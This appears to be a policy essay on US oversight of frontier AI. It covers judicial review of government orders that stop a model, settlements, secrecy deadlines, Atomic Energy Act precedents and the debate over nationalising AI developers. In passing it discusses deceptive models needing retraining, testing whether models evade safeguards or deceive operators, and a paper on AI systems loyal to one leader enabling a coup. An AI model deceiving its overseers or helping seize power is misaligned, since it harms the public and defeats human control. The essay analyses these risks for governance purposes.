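A judge could hold a closed hearing before a long stop takes effect, or within days of an emergency one. In 2007 Yahoo refused a government demand for foreign users' communications and argued its case before the FISA court, which meets in secret. The court ordered it to comply in 2008, the government threatened fines of at least $250,000 a day, and an appeals panel upheld the demand that August. Yahoo lost, but the judges heard from a well-funded opponent that knew the system, which they rarely do in surveillance cases. A developer resisting a stop would have similar resources and knowledge.

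There is no such contest if the developer and the government settle. Anthropic needed its models back quickly and expected to keep dealing with the same officials, so it had good reasons to bargain. A judge should therefore have to approve settlements too, after a cleared adviser has argued for the public. American antitrust law offers a precedent. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, it must publish the terms for comment, and a court decides whether they serve the public interest. If the model is secret, the adviser's arguments would have to replace some of the public comments.

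Judges may also defer too readily to officials who invoke national security. Time limits would help because the government would have to justify any longer stop. When a federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it for good reason. Under the same limit, Commerce would have had to defend its June order before a judge on June 26. The law could also require officials to choose the narrowest measure that works. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies. Lieu's bill lists some, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. An inspector might only need to cut an internal model's access to the internet or to other models' training code.

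When the danger is real, an order with a short time limit could expire before the developer fixes the problem. Retraining a deceptive model could take months, and a company might do little except wait out the order. The judge should be able to renew the order on new evidence, which is another reason for inspectors to keep their access during a stop.

The law could let the government delay publication, but it should set a deadline. The public could read a censored version of the Yahoo appeal ruling within five months, but did not learn the company's name until 2013. For an AI model, the government could announce within days that it had stopped an unnamed system, then publish the reasons once the developer had fixed the problem, or after 90 days if it had not. A judge should decide what to censor, since the company and the officials might both want to hide their mistakes. The report should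 also count the cases in which inspectors recommended a stop and officials refused, because no company would challenge those refusals in court.

Congressional leaders could receive the full order within 48 hours but could not cancel it. If they thought officials were abusing the power or had ignored a serious warning, they could demand an explanation, change the law or, as a last resort, read the order aloud in the chamber.

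## Whether government access leads to state control

An official who can inspect a model and order its developer to stop might go on to tell the developer what to build, which some people fear and others want. They expect this to happen in five steps: officials see the models, set security rules for them, influence who may use them, claim priority for the state's own work, and finally direct the research. By early December 2026, the US government had begun the first four, mostly through voluntary arrangements backed by occasional threats.

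### How far the government has gone

Under Executive Order 14409, officials see a model before release only if its developer volunteers it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA can still label a model as covered, using a benchmark the company cannot see or contest. "You can decline the program," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. "You can't decline the label." He is right. The order attaches no duties to the label, but a later law could.

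The final version of the order asks for up to 30 days of government access to each model. An earlier version asked for 90, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. Companies can evidently push back when the president sympathises with them.

What the government holds after a review matters more than how long the review takes. A developer can end officials' access to a model they test on its servers, but officials who have the weights can run and retrain the model without the company. The order does not mention weights, but Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would let the secretary of energy demand them, along with the model's code and training data. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the bill would also require the testing programme to propose ways to manage it, "including potential nationalization."

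The government has so far offered companies help with security. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The officials may share intelligence about threats, strengthen the protection of data centres and help vet staff. A company has good reason to accept, since it would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service alone. Vetting is the kind of help most likely to lead to greater government control, because officials who judge which researchers are safe to employ gain some influence over the research.

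Officials already help choose which trusted partners get early access to a model, and in June the Commerce Department briefly decided who could use two of Anthropic's models. The partnerships and the joint selection depend on the company's consent, but the June order did not.

The memorandum's strongest requirements concern the state's own use of AI. Agencies must get the most advanced models to national-security staff "without delay." They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

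Some of this is reasonable, since soldiers should not lose a tool in the middle of an operation. But the same terms could stop a developer from quickly correcting a dangerous fault in the military's version of a model. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

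The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on keeping its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal court issued an injunction against the designation. The department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts. A Fortune article reposted on SoylentNews said this would have amounted to "a sort of soft nationalization."

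Nobody in government yet directs a developer's research. A member of the public asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department a human-level AI. She said no, because "we control which models we deploy." A president who wanted to go further would face legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and Anthropic alone may be worth $900 billion.

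### Whether one step causes the next

Neither of the two most coercive episodes of 2026 began with a government inspection. The Defense Department fought Anthropic over how the department could use models it had bought. Amazon's researchers, not government testers, found the weakness that led to the June suspension. Officials did not need a right to inspect models in either case, so a developer that shut out cleared overseers would gain little protection from a government that wanted its models.

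People who see a model can still come to want it, as the theory of gradual control predicts. After the Mythos demonstration, for example, one House aide was more convinced that federal agencies needed such models, though one person's reaction is weak evidence.

Fear of a takeover could also weaken oversight before any takeover happens. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column, argues that investing in superintelligence could leave developers worse off either way, because they lose the money if the models disappoint, and if the models succeed, Washington may "insist on monopolizing them." A developer that believed this would have a strong reason to understate what its internal models could do, which is what a cleared overseer most needs to know.

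### What the Atomic Energy Acts show

Nuclear energy is the usual precedent for state control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the material that fuels bombs and reactors, and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Information about weapons and nuclear power became "restricted data," which was secret from the start unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to more of the information they needed.

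| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main facilities | Government owns nearly all | Companies may own reactors under licence | Companies own models and most data centres |
| Scarce input | Government owns all nuclear fuel | Government keeps ownership until 1964 | Companies buy advanced chips; exports need licences |
| Knowledge | Secret by default | Secret by default, with wider access for industry | Much published; newest methods are trade secrets |
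| Money | Congress | Congress and private investors | Mostly investors and customers |

The government had built the atomic bomb itself, so it began with full control of nuclear work and later gave some of it up. There was no private nuclear industry for it to inspect and then take over. The Acts therefore cannot show that access leads to control, let alone how often, but they do show that Congress can create a monopoly by ordinary law and later relax it.

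Secrecy rules can outlast government ownership. The US government's monopoly on nuclear reactors lasted eight years, but the rule on restricted data is still in force. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied largely on public sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A temporary government AI project could likewise leave behind rules that keep researchers from discussing safety problems long after the companies get their models back.

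A similar monopoly would be much harder to create for AI. Several companies in several countries already train frontier models, and anyone can download somewhat weaker ones. Even the atomic monopoly held against other countries only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb developed with the help of spies. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are expensive and few factories can make them. A government might gain control of the largest data centres even if it could not control the ideas behind the models.

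Gibbons (2026) adds in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a nuclear weapon kills directly when a president orders its use, whereas she expects AI to do harm mostly after release, when people misuse models at scale. This is a good argument against copying nuclear rules for public models. It is weaker for a model that only its developer uses, because a few people decide what that model does, as they do with a nuclear weapon.

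### A nuclear bill and a new Manhattan Project

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (2026) on July 27. Its sponsors describe a testing programme, not the nuclear-style licensing regime its name suggests. The Energy Department's national laboratories would check whether advanced models could reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade safeguards or deceive their operators. The programme would last seven years, and the department would report to Congress within a year and annually after that, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

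The bill would cover companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years and, Deseret News (2026) reports, those that had used a very large amount of computing to train a model. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that the programme was research and "not putting guardrails on it," though he expected legislators to discuss guardrails later. Koopman and others worry that testing will lead to regulation, but a careful legislature would also test before regulating.

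The bill does borrow from nuclear law in its definition of an "AI nuclear incident," which includes a model generating restricted data. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as making such data secret no matter who produces it. If a private company's model worked out part of a nuclear weapon design, the result could therefore be secret, and auditors without clearance could not lawfully see it. Even a company that wanted open scrutiny would need cleared overseers for that part of its work.

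In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The original Manhattan Project employed private contractors under military direction. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Those contracts would make the government a dominant customer with strong influence over the work, but the companies' ownership would not change.

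Congress has not created such a programme. The White House has announced plans to invest $5 billion in its Genesis Mission, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), but the mission applies AI to science across government agencies.

### The dispute over a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to resemble the Defense Department's dealings with weapons makers more than outright nationalisation. He thought private companies could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that elected leaders and a military chain of command should decide its use. Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's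 *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs." His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, rejects rescuing the owners and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership would address his objection to the owners, but it would not by itself loosen the industry's tie to the security agencies, which might run the models more directly than before.

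The strongest argument for a state project is protection against theft, because governments have experience guarding secrets and can give staff security clearances. The argument that it would improve accountability is weaker. Gibbons points out that an American president can already order a nuclear strike alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to a president would give it to someone voters chose, but could still leave one person in charge.

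*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines that danger. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. The paper recommends spreading capabilities and information among several independent groups, including different branches of government, because the danger could come from a company's executives as well as from a head of state or military officers. This is a reason for cleared oversight but against giving one agency exclusive access.

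Free-market critics distrust any government role. Thierer sees the secret federal review as a disguised form of licensing. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that handing control to the government is dangerous and that developers should instead train models to refuse to take part in abuses. Such training might restrain an official who used a company's standard model. But NSPM-11 lets agencies customise commercial models or build their own, so they could remove the restraint.

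Administration officials answer that their programme is voluntary and defensive. The White House order bars the use of its review provisions to create mandatory licensing, and most of it concerns protecting computer systems. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The officials' description of the order is accurate, but it leaves out the threat to Anthropic and the June suspension, which are also part of how the administration treats developers.

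Nobody has run a state-led frontier AI project, so these arguments show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Much depends on who holds office, which nobody can predict from the atomic history or a theory of institutions.

### Separating the inspectors from the users

An intelligence agency is a poor choice as the only overseer if the aim is to keep inspection from becoming control. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered frontier model. Under NSPM-11, the same director helps set up exchanges through which agencies share AI models and data for their missions. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model submitted for review, but the White House has withheld the framework that should contain them, so outsiders cannot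 check whether the NSA is allowed to use a reviewed model in its own work.

The administration has combined the roles elsewhere too. Emil Michael, who publicly argued the Defense Department's side against Anthropic, is also building the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's leaders have warned companies they will not tolerate late notice. Early warnings are valuable, but a company may hesitate to describe a new model's abilities to an official who buys AI for the military.

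An independent body, such as one of the verifiers proposed in the *FRONTIER Act*, would have no operations of its own in which to use the models. It could still pass what it learned to agencies that wanted the models, so the law would need to forbid those agencies from using inspection records for procurement or operations. The law should also require the body to tell Congress whenever an agency asked for access.

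Legislators are less certain to prevent state control than they may seem. The proposal to study nationalisation is in a senator's bill, the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project advises Congress, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed a cautious agency to expand. But any lasting takeover would need a law and a great deal of money, and Congress controls both. If AI research moved into the government, Congress would regain the budget power that it lacks over private developers. It could use that power well only if more than a few members knew about the work. During the Second World War, a few congressional leaders secretly agreed to fund the atomic bomb, and most other members had no chance to object.
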